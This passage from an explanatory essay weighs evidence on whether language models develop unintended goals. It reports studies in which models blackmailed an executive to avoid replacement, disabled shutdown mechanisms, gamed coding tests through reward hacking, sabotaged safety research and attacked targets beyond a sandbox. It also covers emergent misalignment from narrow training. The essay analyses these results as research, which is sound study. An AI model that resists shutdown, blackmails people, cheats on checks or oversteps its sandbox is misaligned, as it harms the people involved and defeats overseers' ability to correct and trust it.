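where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick A about 84% of the time. Such scores fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those models also had fewer circular preferences. Some of the implied rates of exchange were ones that no developer would have asked for. GPT-4o, for example, seemed to value human lives differently depending on the country.

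Brown and Young found a similar ordering in agents that moved towards the objects they favoured. A language model's answers to a questionnaire are further from action, so they are at most evidence of a trade-off that nobody wrote down. The answers might also reflect opinions that the model has absorbed from human text and can repeat consistently without acting on them elsewhere.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that language models' preferences are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they report that models' apparent values shift with small changes in how researchers ask about them. GPT-4o's apparent preference for lives in some countries over others largely disappeared when it had a neutral option.

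The neutral option matters because a forced choice makes preferences look complete even when they aren't. Thornley's booking program has no preference between a quiet room and a large one, but if it had to choose, a researcher could fit a utility function to its answers. Random answers would not fit a single scale well, so the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found still needs an explanation. But it could reflect only how a model answers when it has to choose, in which case a user who lets it decline would see different behavior.

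### Resisting shutdown and replacement

Tests in which a model resists shutdown look like better evidence for a new final goal, since no one asks a model to preserve itself. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments from the previous year, in which some models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. In the best-known scenario, a model that handled a company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4, then a leading model, used blackmail in 96% of runs.

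In that version, the model also had instructions to pursue a goal that the replacement would have worked against. Blackmail could therefore have been a subgoal, like the coffee robot disabling its off switch. The researchers tested this by adding a statement that the replacement would share the goal. Some models still resorted to blackmail, even though their task no longer gave them an obvious reason to stay on. This could indicate a motive beyond the task.

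Role play is a strong rival explanation. The scenario gave the model a threat, a deadline and a damaging secret, and the model had learned from many stories in which characters use such secrets. It could continue the story convincingly without having any stake in its own survival. One result counts against the simplest form of this explanation. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in about 7% of those in which it concluded that the scenario was a test. A model that was only playing a part might be expected to use blackmail more often when it believed it was being tested.

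Mythos 5 showed the opposite pattern in the flag exercises, where it took harmful actions while claiming that its surroundings were fake. The two findings are compatible because the models may have suspected different things. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, while one that believes its targets are simulated for a hacking exercise has an excuse to attack them. In both cases, whatever led to the action might also have produced the stated belief, so neither correlation proves that the belief caused the action.

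Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) used a simpler test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Models worked through a series of simple problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working, some even after being told to allow the shutdown. Since they still had problems to solve, this supports the view that they avoided shutdown as a subgoal of completing the task.

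The instructions were also ambiguous, because they told the models both to complete the problems and to permit a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the instructions to say that allowing shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tried. Schlatter and colleagues later found that some models still interfered despite more explicit instructions, and that the rate depended heavily on the instructions' wording and position in the prompt. Wording that emphasised self-preservation also affected the rate. A model with a firm final goal of survival should have had much the same reason to resist in all these versions, so a mixture of task completion and sensitivity to cues explains the results better than such a goal does.

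To separate these motives, an experiment would need to give the model no unfinished work, no dramatic story and no instruction that it could read as a reason to keep running. If the model still gave up something significant to keep running, in many different settings, the case for survival as a final goal would be much stronger.

### Unwanted traits that spread

In the shutdown tests, the pressure came from the situation, but researchers have also changed models' general behavior by training them on a narrow task. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose to the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over people. The same code did not have this effect when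 the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

The control suggests that the model did not simply learn to write bad code. The training examples fitted both a narrow habit of writing bad code and a general tendency to act like someone who wishes the user harm, much as the red-door mazes fitted two objectives. Training reinforced some of the broader tendency. This supports the claim that training can produce a disposition nobody specified. Of the four meanings, this disposition is closest to a learned stand-in.

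It is less clear whether the disposition amounts to a goal. Most of the evidence consists of short answers, and a model can give villainous answers without pursuing a goal. Researchers at OpenAI later traced much of the effect to internal activity associated with villainous characters, and found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo it. A change in the character that the model imitates would explain both results without any new goal.

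Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, can have similar effects. A model might, for example, make a broken program pass its tests. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study in which researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on real coding tasks. When the model learned to cheat, it did much worse on all of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, including sabotage of safety research, although nobody had trained it to behave in these ways.

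The same study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misconduct, although the model kept cheating. The reward was the same with and without this permission, so the reward alone cannot explain the wider misconduct. A plausible explanation is that permission made cheating compatible with being a helpful assistant, whereas forbidden cheating reinforced whatever the model associated with breaking rules.

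Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. For its assessment, it built a simplified simulation of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. None of eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. The variant's task was to obtain a flag that it could not obtain honestly, so it was still pursuing its assigned task, at least in form. Its behaviour is strong evidence that flawed rewards can teach a model to put success ahead of the limits its designers intended, but only indirect evidence about Mythos 5, which did not attack in this simulation and whose training Anthropic had not deliberately corrupted.
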